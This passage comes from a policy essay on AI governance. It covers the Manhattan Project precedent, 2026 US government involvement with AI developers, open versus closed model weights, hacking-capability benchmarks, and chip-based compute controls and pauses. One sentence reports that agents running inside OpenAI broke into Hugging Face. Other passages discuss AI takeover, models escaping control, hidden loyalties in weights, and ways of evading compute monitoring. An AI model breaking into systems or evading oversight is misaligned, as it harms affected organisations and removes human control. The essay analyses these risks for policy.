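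These papers differ from Hadshar and Davidson's analysis more in emphasis than in facts. *AGI and World Government* explains only what becomes more desirable if the first project might rule the world, and does not claim that a government project is best overall. The proposal for an international project tentatively supports one, but its author has since become more hesitant, because they now expect AI research to accelerate less dramatically and companies' ordinary incentives to solve alignment to work better. If development is gradual, competitors have time to respond and there is less need for a monopoly.

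### The atomic precedent

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the most familiar example of a government taking charge of a dangerous technology. The first bomb exploded in July 1945, only about three years after the US Army took over the work in 1942. That speed doesn't show that merging existing developers makes them faster, because no American industry had been trying to build a bomb beforehand.

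The Manhattan Project's secrecy concentrated knowledge among very few people. Most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Despite the secrecy, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, passed designs to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy of an American bomb in 1949.

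The project's history also supports Hadshar and Davidson's worry about pausing, because it shows that a project begun as a race can take on other purposes and continue after the race is over. Its founders had feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944, American investigators had found strong evidence that Germany was nowhere near one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for this reason, but the work continued and the United States used the bombs against Japan.

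In 1946, American officials proposed a plan for international control of atomic energy that was more ambitious than an international AGI project modelled on Intelsat. The Acheson–Lilienthal report called for an international authority to own uranium mines and run every dangerous stage of production. Bernard Baruch took a revised version to the United Nations, adding punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted American disarmament first, and the plan failed. A country that is ahead may find it easy to promise to share control later, but its rivals have to trust it until then.

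In 1946, Congress moved atomic energy from the army to a civilian commission and gave the government a monopoly on the materials for bombs. The same law largely ended cooperation with Britain, which built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. American democracy survived the government's monopoly, and in 1954 Congress relaxed some of the restrictions by letting private companies own nuclear reactors.

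The Manhattan Project offers only limited reassurance about AI. Atomic bombs were of little use to anyone who wanted to take over the United States, because they can't run a ministry, monitor dissidents or replace soldiers who refuse an order. The project also needed more than 100,000 workers, whereas an AI project might eventually need very few and so would have fewer potential whistleblowers. A bomb has no goals of its own, so the precedent provides almost no evidence about whether a single project would prevent misalignment.

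### How far the US government has gone

The US government has not merged the leading developers, but during 2026 it became much more involved in their decisions, mostly by using powers it already had. One reader of Hadshar and Davidson's analysis had predicted that the government would take control of AGI projects without centralising them.

In March 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a term officials usually reserve for companies linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts. One judge paused it, but an appeals court refused to in a separate case, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

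On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and computer security. It called for classified tests of AI models, according to a summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Officials feared that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's order took both models offline for nearly three weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to a government request to initially limit a new model to a small group of trusted partners.

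Officials were now helping to decide when companies could sell their models, although Congress had not created a licensing system. The public couldn't easily judge those decisions. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, arguing that the public needed to be able to oversee the government as well.

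The administration has also discussed owning part of the companies. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI as Trump explores AI* (Thubron, 2026) describes preliminary talks about developers voluntarily giving the government shares, possibly to pay a dividend to American households. Anthropic was reportedly not involved. The government had already taken nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, without board seats. Similar stakes in AI companies would not merge them, but they would make the government an owner of businesses it also regulated. If it owned part of every leading developer, it might also have less reason to keep them competing.

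In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, accepted internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary, although *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) says Washington was considering making it legally binding. None of the reported commitments would require the companies to share their chips or models, and each company would hire its own auditor.

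On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is a task force, not a laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* says that, under its charter, the force will recommend how to respond to AI incidents using existing powers. Clayton's stated priority was speed, because "the risk of not being first is high," as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). This suggests the government could increase its influence over the companies without easing the race that supporters of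 a merger want to end.

The Justice Department announced a task force of its own in November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force will coordinate law enforcement involving AI. Prosecutors may have to notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges. This could prevent conflicting cases, but it would also give a few political appointees early knowledge of investigations into AI companies and a chance to influence those investigations.

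These steps fall well short of the nationalisation that Ackerman called for in October. The companies still compete and still own their models. But Hadshar and Davidson value competition partly because it keeps several centres of power independent of the government, and developers become less independent if they all need the same officials' goodwill to release a model.

Some developers want to give the government more formal authority. In his November proposal, Amodei suggested letting the government block training runs as well as releases. OpenAI's leaders argued for shared limits on how far AI could surpass humans. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as an attempt to burden smaller competitors, according to Ya Libnan.

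On 3 December, administration officials met the accord's signatories to set deadlines. The companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force had 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in AI, so its report would be due around the beginning of February.

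## What limits on open weights and model access gain and cost

A government can limit who gets AI models without merging the companies that make them. It can forbid developers to publish model weights, or require them to offer their strongest models only to approved customers. Some supporters of such limits worry about misuse and want to keep dangerous abilities away from malicious people. Others worry about misalignment and want every model to stay where its developer can monitor, correct and withdraw it. A limit that serves one of these aims may do little for the other.

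### What closed weights protect against

The misuse argument for limiting access is strongest for models that could help someone kill many people or shut down a power grid. A company that runs such a model on its own machines can watch for suspicious requests, ban users, and fix safeguards that people have learned to bypass. A developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in July 2026. People who download the model can remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring.

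AISI also credits open models with benefits. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' data to anyone, and the supplier can't later change or discontinue it. A rule against publishing models would take these benefits away from many honest users to stop a few dangerous ones. That makes sense if the dangerous users could cause a catastrophe, but much less if the worst they could do is write more convincing spam.

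The misalignment case for limiting open weights is weaker at present, mainly because open models trail the frontier. The systems most likely to escape control are the newest ones, and developers use those internally before anyone else has access. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running inside OpenAI, so a ban on open weights would not have prevented the break-in. If an open model months behind the frontier began pursuing its own goals, people could use stronger closed models to contain it.

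This reassurance has limits, because nobody can recall an open model or make everyone who holds a copy replace it. The danger would be much greater if a misaligned model were also capable enough to earn money and rent computers for itself. A government that waits for proof of this danger may be too late to restrict the weights.

Open weights also help people study misalignment. AISI says that some safety research needs them, including part of its own. Outsiders who have a model's weights can look inside it for a hidden loyalty instead of only questioning it. For misalignment, the argument for closed weights therefore depends on the risk that a future model will be both dangerous and widely copied. Keeping weights closed to prevent that means giving up some of the research that might reveal the danger.

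### How much time closed weights buy

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the open model with the highest score on Epoch AI's capability index. The lag was the number of days since the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that open model.

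The result depends on what "clearly better" means. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It used a lenient standard, counting an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. The index also leaves out models that leading companies haven't released. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Some of that difference could come from companies that host open models badly, which would make the models look worse on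 private tests than they are.

Hacking is the ability that currently worries governments most, and AISI tested models for it. It gave them 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran longer tests in simulated company networks. In one, a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model that was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests.

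AISI trusts the short tasks more than the simulated networks because it had fewer networks to test with. Those networks also had no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI did not tune the open models for the tests, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are. AISI also warns that the estimate can't predict how quickly open models will match two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were far better at hacking than their predecessors.

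The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its hacking ability was about four months behind and its overall ability about six. Two months earlier, CAISI (2026) had put another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, eight months behind overall. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 also show how much the gap varies by task:

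| Test (scores in per cent) | GLM-5.2, open | Opus 4.8, closed | Mythos Preview, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known software flaws into working attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| Fixing real software problems (public test) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Answering expert science questions (public test) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |

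All three models answer almost every science question correctly, so that test no longer shows differences between them. On the harder hacking test, Mythos Preview's score was nearly three times GLM-5.2's. Even a lag of a few months can therefore mean a large difference in what the models can do, particularly just after a big advance.

Z.ai has since published GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That is a longer lag than AISI found on its short tasks, but Barry used a different measure, so we can't tell from the two figures whether the gap has started to widen again.

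In November the testing company Vals compared models in two simulated break-ins. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that an OpenAI model available only to approved users met about 81% of the objectives, while a DeepSeek model that anyone can download met 73%. The gap was larger in the harder scenario, which required breaking into one company to reach another: the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21. However, an attempt with the DeepSeek model cost about $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for the OpenAI model, so an attacker with a fixed budget could try many more times with the weaker model.

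All these figures measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, not what a law against open weights would achieve, since the lag appeared without such a law. Companies kept their best models closed mostly for their own reasons, and the developers who publish weights needed time to catch up.

### Using the delay to prepare

Delaying access to a dangerous ability by a few months won't keep it from terrorists permanently. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should use such delays to prepare for when everyone has the ability. She accepts that AI may help people carry out attacks that kill thousands or millions, and that some people will try. But she disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about the remedy, because she thinks trying to deny terrorists these abilities indefinitely would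 fail and also become oppressive.

Her argument depends on the difference between the frontier and a fixed level of ability. The best model in the world gets more expensive to train every year, so a government can keep track of the few companies that can afford one. But the cost of matching any particular model keeps falling. If better algorithms halve the necessary computing power every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.6 million to match in four years, even if chips did not improve. Helping a novice make smallpox takes a fixed level of ability, so once one model can do it, cheaper models will later be able to do it too.

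Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking in the same way. At first inspectors would only have to watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more intrusive every year and catch a smaller share of the bomb makers.

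She uses "adaptation buffer" for the time between when people can foresee that AI will soon have a dangerous ability and when that ability is widely available. In that time, a government could help power companies rebuild their computer security, make DNA suppliers screen their orders, and stockpile masks. She offers these as sketches and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had made a similar case a year earlier, describing adaptation as a complement to controls on what AI can do.

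A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying an open release for a year, which makes the buffer end later, or by improving forecasts, which makes it start earlier. Toner supports limited restrictions such as the one-year delay. In 2025 she thought AI companies' tests already gave clear warning of models that could help novices make known pathogens, so the buffer for that danger had begun. The lag between closed and open models is only the last part of the buffer. The time before that lag matters a great deal for biology, because new vaccine factories take years to build, while a browser company can send out a repair within days.

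Events in autumn 2026 gave an early indication of how well a buffer works for computer security. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) says he had recently called fears about open models exaggerated. In his view, GLM-5.3 had reached the hacking ability that made Mythos Preview alarming in April, and little had changed more than a month after its release. Then so many serious software flaws came to light that people began to speak of "Black October". Lambert still thinks the world is coping, but he is less sure "fine" was the right word and would now describe the situation as an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry makes software.

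The flaws don't settle the argument. Lambert mostly describes people finding and fixing them, which is how defenders are supposed to use the time. He also cites a report that the specialists who respond to attacks were overstretched, which suggests that the time was barely enough. Nobody has shown how many of the flaws were found with open models and how many with closed ones. An attacker also needs more than a flaw. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a demonstration website that could take files from visitors using Firefox, but a criminal would still have had to get people to visit it.

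Toner admits that her strategy could fail if AI improves very quickly and several new dangers arrive within a few years. She also says it does not cover AI takeover. People have long experience of adapting to new weapons, but they have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves. She suspects that some advocates of nonproliferation talk about terrorists because a takeover sounds outlandish, even though they worry more about a takeover. If so, they should want control over the few most capable models rather than a permanent ban on every model that could help a terrorist, which would burden ordinary users for decades.

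### Whether open models disperse power

The main political argument for open weights is that they stop a few companies from controlling a technology that everyone needs. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes this argument for countries that have almost no AI chips. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins in which only 30 countries hosted public cloud centres with the processors that AI needs. The United States and China together had 49 of these centres, and the rest of the world had 52. A country without such centres can't train a leading model, however good its laws or engineers are.

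A country that cannot train its own model can still download one. Its health ministry could adapt a small model to the local language and run it on ordinary servers. If governments restricted open weights, the ministry would have to send its data to a foreign company and accept whatever terms the company set.

When a US order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, an organisation abroad that had built its work around either model could only wait or switch to another. The order would not have affected an organisation running an open model on its own servers.

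Gomes also thinks restrictions would push people towards unsupervised sources. He points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and to a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. This evidence is indirect, because the smugglers were evading controls on chips and the employees were breaking their own companies' rules. Both cases show that people get around restrictions on AI, but neither shows how many would look for illicit weights if governments banned open ones, or whether they would be the people a government most needs to stop.

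In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) expects superhuman AI to disempower most people by moving much of economic and social life into systems run by a handful of giant companies. Open weights might not prevent this kind of concentration, because rivals with a free copy of the model would still lack the companies' data centres and customers.

Open operating systems are a precedent for open-weight models. Linux is free to copy and runs a large share of the world's servers, yet three American companies dominate the cloud computing business that relies on it. Free software lowered the cost of building services for them and for smaller rivals, but it did not give those rivals comparable data centres. Google publishes the core of its phone operating system, Android, but still controls the app store that most Android phones outside China use.

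When American sanctions cut Huawei off from Google's services in 2019, the company could keep using the open-source part of Android while it built a replacement. The open code did not make Huawei Google's equal, and Huawei's phone sales outside China fell sharply. But because of that code, the United States could not simply switch Huawei's phones off. Open AI models probably offer similar protection. They make it harder to cut someone off but do much less to stop the largest companies from growing larger.

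That protection is also weak because whoever publishes the model decides what goes into it. A country that relies on downloaded weights can keep its copy forever, but the copy may contain a hidden loyalty, and the country can't make the developer publish the next model. Gomes acknowledges that the openness that gives poorer countries some independence also lets people remove a model's safeguards. He would address this with controls built into chips and an international body like the one that inspects nuclear sites, but that approach would create new powers too.

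Aguirre would rather avoid having to choose who should have autonomous superhuman AI. He wants governments to prevent anyone from building it and to encourage capable but limited tools instead. If it didn't exist, nobody could use it to dominate everyone else, and nobody could leak it. But his plan depends on hard limits on computing power, so someone would still have to decide who enforces those limits.

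### Who got the hacking models of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public, because the model was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Lambert quotes Anthropic's reasoning that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people who would not use them safely. The selected firms would have time to repair their software before the capabilities spread.

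According to a social media post that Mediafax reproduced, Anthropic chose 13 large American firms to receive the model, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and one bank, JPMorganChase. It barred Chinese firms, according to the same post.

The post summarises a paper that compared the 13 with 267 Chinese technology firms. The selected firms each disclosed about 36 more flaws a month than expected, a rise of roughly 120% on a base of 29. Their own security teams went from finding about four flaws a month to finding 32. Independent researchers who had earned rewards for reporting flaws in these firms' software moved on to other companies' products, so some firms outside the programme may also have benefited.

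The comparison exaggerates the effect if firms like Apple and Google would have found more flaws anyway in a year of widespread attention to AI and security. The rise shrank to about 40% when the comparison group was 26 large firms from outside China. The paper also counts only the flaws that firms disclosed, and does not measure how many attacks the repairs prevented. Even the smaller figure suggests that early access helped the firms that had it.

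How widely the benefit spreads depends on which firms get access. A repair to Windows or the Chrome browser also protects users outside Project Glasswing, such as a hospital in Brazil, while a repair to a bank's internal systems protects that bank and its customers. To spread the benefit as widely as possible, a developer would start with the people who maintain software that everyone else relies on, including volunteers who maintain free software and could never pay for access.

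OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. In November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security research, for selected customers in one tier of the programme. OpenAI said security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks, Calif and Cisco were already using the model, and that it would widen access over time.

In both programmes a private company decided which firms would be better protected than their competitors, and firms left out had no formal way to appeal. During the summer the US government began to share these decisions when it asked OpenAI to limit a new model to trusted partners at first. This gave a say to people who answer to voters, but it also made access more likely to depend on nationality, which Buterin had warned against. Hospitals in Britain and China run much of the same software, and criminals attack both.

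Approved users also gain the ability to attack, because a model that finds flaws in a company's own software can find them in a rival's or a foreign government's. No evidence has emerged that the firms in these programmes have used their access to attack anyone, and the developers can monitor what they do. But the developers themselves always have the full model, as Howard objected, and that would matter more if the model could do more than hack.

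So far, the short lag of open models has limited this advantage. By November, according to the Vals tests, anyone could download a model that performed nearly as well as one of OpenAI's restricted models. The firms that Anthropic excluded in April therefore had weaker tools for some months rather than permanently. The short lag also limits the safety benefit, because criminals can download the open model too. Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals, thinks the low prices help defenders, because small companies can now afford to test their own systems.

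### When foreign developers keep publishing

How much time a restriction gains depends on what people can get elsewhere. If an American company is about to publish a model that is two months ahead of the best open model from abroad, blocking the release keeps that level of ability out of public hands for about two more months. Blocking it gains no time if people can already download a model that is just as good.

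Most of the strongest open models in 2026 came from China, including GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi. American open models have at times been behind Chinese ones. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's larger open model, published in August 2025, scored five points lower than one Alibaba had published eleven days earlier. On this evidence, a law that stopped only American developers from publishing weights would have done very little to delay attackers. It could do more if an American company took the lead in open models.

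The drawbacks would start immediately. American researchers would have fewer domestic models to study, and foreign users who wanted an open model would choose a Chinese one. CAISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions at a much higher rate than the American models it tested, so some of those users would end up with weaker safeguards. The United States would also lose influence. In a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Toner compared good American open models to Hollywood as a source of influence abroad. She still wanted developers to keep their most advanced systems closed at first, while people studied the new risks.

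A government could try to make the law work by blocking foreign models as well. It would then have to police downloads, search company servers and punish people for holding a file that is legal in other countries. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that nuclear nonproliferation has required decades of diplomacy, a permanent inspectorate and at times military confrontation. If the blocking succeeded, it would concentrate power in the few companies with approved models, because domestic users would depend on them entirely. Foreign attackers would still have the same tools as before.

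Withholding the strongest closed models differs from limiting open weights because no foreign developer has yet published a model equal to them. This restriction gave defenders some extra months in 2026. It may also have slowed developers of open models, who sometimes train on closed models' answers and can't do so without access to the model. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

This approach also has a drawback. Each time a company holds back a new model, a small group gets to use it before everyone else. At the current pace, that group is perhaps half a year ahead, and others can catch up with any particular model fairly soon. But if AI begins to do most of the research, the same head start could put the group too far ahead for anyone else to catch up.

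Chinese developers may also restrict themselves, as Moonshot did when it left advanced hacking skills out of Kimi 3.1. A shared rule of this kind would delay attackers longer than any American law, and it would not require either country to choose which companies deserved protection. But a single developer that did not follow it could undo most of the benefit with one release.

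## Whether compute controls and pauses need a dangerous enforcer

Governments that want to slow or stop AI development usually look first to the chips that developers need for training, because chips cannot be freely copied the way published weights can. The mildest controls only require sellers to know who their customers are. The strictest would put nearly every large AI computer in the world under inspection, perhaps for decades. The inspectors would then have power over computers that whole economies may come to depend on.

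### Why chips are the usual point of control

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare chips with the data, algorithms and skilled people that developers also need. Once published, a better algorithm can spread worldwide within hours, and officials have no good way to measure talent. But they can count chips, and while one company is using a chip, nobody else can. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, usually in very large data centres that use a lot of power. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023.

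Very few companies can make the chips. When the paper appeared, Nvidia designed more than 90% of the AI processors in data centres. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build. A government with influence over these companies can affect AI development almost everywhere. It can also leave most computer users alone, because fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022 were AI chips for data centres.

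This influence will probably weaken as algorithms improve, chips get cheaper, and developers learn to spread a training run over many small sites. Some potentially dangerous models need little computing power. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth as much as GPT-4. Chip controls work best against the few most expensive general models, which are also the main concern of people who fear an AI takeover. Controls can also undermine themselves by giving a country that cannot buy foreign chips a strong reason to build its own supply chain.

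### From export rules to a worldwide cap

Export rules let a government see who is buying chips, but not what the buyers do with them. Customer checks go a little further by requiring cloud companies to identify who is renting their computing power. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, called for such checks on foreign customers who rented enough power for a training run of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Sastry and colleagues calculated that a run of that size would cost at least $100 million, so the checks would not have affected students or small companies.

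A government could also require developers to report large training runs, or keep a registry of where every AI chip is. It would then know who had the means to train a powerful model. To find out whether anyone was training one, it would have to monitor workloads, the jobs that the chips are running. For example, an inspector might check whether a data centre was secretly training a new model while its operator claimed it was answering customers' questions.

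Stronger controls would let someone intervene. Chips could stop working unless an authority renewed their licences, a risky training run could require approval from each of several parties, or manufacturers could limit the connections between chips so that nobody could combine too many. A worldwide cap would apply several of these controls in every country.

Proposals for a cap differ widely in how many people they would affect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international agreements on AI. Only four of them specify limits, and the thresholds at which they would ban training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. Aguirre, who wants caps both on training and on how fast AI systems can run, would start regulating computers at a speed equivalent to about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the strictest plan would start at 16.

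Sastry and colleagues warn that these powers are "a double-edged sword". Large companies could influence the regulator and use it against competitors, and a government could use its control over computing to suppress dissent. An official who knew where every AI chip was and could switch it off remotely might disable an opposition newspaper's systems just before an election. Hackers would also target the remote switch, and spies would want the records of who was using which chips. Ngo, who criticised safety campaigners for seeking power, is one of the paper's authors.

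They propose five limits on such controls:

- Leave out small-scale computing and chips that are not meant for AI.
- Use technology that protects privacy.
- Control chips only to prevent harms so large that punishing someone afterwards would not be enough.
- Review the rules at least once a year.
- Provide legal safeguards such as appeals to a court, protection for whistleblowers and public reports.

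The first of these limits gets harder to keep as algorithms improve. If a small cluster of chips can eventually train a dangerous model, the regulator must either extend its controls to small clusters or accept that some dangerous training will escape them. Sastry and colleagues choose the second option. They expect risky capabilities to spread to computers that nobody can govern. Like Toner, they want society to use the time before that happens to build defences.

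### Whether officials can police chips like uranium

Supporters of chip controls often compare chips to uranium. For decades, inspectors have kept accounts of nuclear material from the mine to the power station, which has helped keep the number of countries with nuclear weapons low. Sastry and colleagues find the comparison encouraging but note two problems. Chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at a border will not find them. Also, people who download a published AI model can skip the expensive training, while people with a published bomb design still have to enrich the uranium.

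A forum writer who says he played a leading role in advising the US government on export controls for AI chips raises a more basic objection. AI chips are general-purpose tools, so inspectors would have to look at how people were using them. Uranium, by contrast, has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can confirm that a power station is not helping to make a bomb without knowing who uses its electricity or for what. The writer spent months searching for a method that would detect only the excessively dangerous uses of AI chips and leave everyone else's privacy intact, and concluded that there was probably none.

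He accepts some export rules and customer checks, but he thinks stricter controls could help create a permanent authoritarian society, particularly while many democracies are getting weaker. He thinks this risk is probably greater than the one the controls are meant to prevent, but this is a judgement, and he doesn't estimate either risk. His technical claim is easier to examine because engineers are trying to build something close to what he could not find.

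The best-known design is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed case containing an AI chip and a second processor that supervises it. Suppose a country has promised not to train any model with more than 10²⁴ operations. The second processor could count the operations and send inspectors a signed message confirming that the chip had kept to the limit, without revealing the developer's data or code. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign messages. It could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it.

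So far, this is only a design. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which is sympathetic to the idea, calls the devices "conceptual". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a 2024 estimate that developing chip mechanisms that could withstand secret cheating by a government would take two to five years. More than a year after that estimate, they knew of no significant progress. They would rely on human inspectors at first, because they think chip owners could probably get round today's remote monitoring.

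Researchers have tried simpler methods on real hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether the electric current a chip draws can reveal what it is doing. The researchers recorded the current of an Nvidia H200 chip during training, during ordinary use of a trained model and during work unrelated to AI. In some recordings, they hid training within a workload declared as ordinary use, as a cheating developer might. A real inspector would face a harder task, with thousands of chips and an owner who might tamper with the sensors.

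Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would measure the amount and kind of computing someone did, not whether it was dangerous. A cap avoids this problem by banning every training run above a certain size. Inspectors would not need to read anyone's data, but the cap would ban training a large model to predict floods as well as one for hacking. A government could therefore protect privacy when regulating training if it was willing to forbid some harmless work.

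The forum writer's objection is harder to answer for the use of existing models. A question about a virus takes about the same amount of computing whether it comes from a vaccine laboratory or a terrorist, so someone would have to read it to tell the difference. Scher and colleagues accept that controlling the use of dangerous models would be more invasive than controlling training. They hoped that controlling use would be unnecessary, because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much. Anthropic's systems now do a growing share of its research, so a halt would probably need to cover some uses of existing models too.

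FlexHEG would also raise the question of who writes the rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that the devices accept updates, because both AI and the rules for it will change. But a single authority that could update every chip could first limit the size of training runs and later switch off particular users' chips. Requiring several independent bodies to sign each update, as in Buterin's plan, would make it difficult to target users this way, but it would also delay urgent repairs.

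### How long chip controls can sustain a pause

Chip controls become less effective during a pause if someone keeps improving algorithms in secret. Suppose a leading developer stops training new models while a hidden rival keeps training with a fraction *f* of the leader's computing power. If the computing power needed for a given level of AI halves every *H* months, the rival catches up after *H* × log₂(1/*f*) months.

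A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power can catch up once the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved 3.3 times, and one with a hundredth needs 6.6 halvings. Carlsmith's catch-up times assume a halving every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated. But their 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, and in December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, or one halving every 4.6 months.

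| How fast the required computing power falls | Rival with 10% catches up in | Rival with 1% catches up in |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| Halves every 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| Halves every 5 months | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| Falls sixfold a year | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

All of these figures assume that algorithms improve at a steady pace. A pause would probably slow this progress, since fewer people would work on algorithms and researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Progress could instead speed up if AI systems did the research, and it can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2. If a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power made a similar discovery, it would need only about four more months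 to catch up at the eight-month rate.

The same calculation shows why a longer pause needs wider surveillance. In the next table, the leader was using 100,000 H100 chips when it stopped. The table lists how many chips would be enough for a rival to match the leader after a given time, if both trained for equally long.

| Length of the pause | Chips needed if the requirement halves every 8 months | Chips needed if it falls sixfold a year |
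|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 35,000 | 17,000 |
| 2 years | 12,500 | 2,800 |
| 5 years | 550 | 13 |
| 10 years | 3 | Fewer than 1 |

Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. At the slower rate in the table, officials trying to maintain a pause would be looking for large buildings after two years, a few server racks in an ordinary office after five, and something that would fit in a bedroom after ten.

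The alternative is to stop people from improving the algorithms, which means watching researchers as well as machines. Carlsmith doubts that one country could be confident another had no secret programme. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty that banned them. If governments expect one another to cheat on algorithms, each has a reason to cheat too, and the race continues in secret even if they all keep their promises about chips.

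Carlsmith also considers how much a pause must reduce the risk from misalignment to be worthwhile. Delay postpones any benefits of safe superintelligence, which might include protection against disease and other catastrophes. He assumes that about 0.75% of people die each year and that the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI is 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both dangers, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misalignment by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight people give to future generations.

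He thinks the first few years would easily meet this standard, because safety researchers would solve the easiest problems first, but later years might not. If so, each extra year tends to help less just as the surveillance has to expand. This favours a pause of a few years over one of several decades, unless alignment is so difficult that a few years would achieve very little.

### A halt governed by the United States and China

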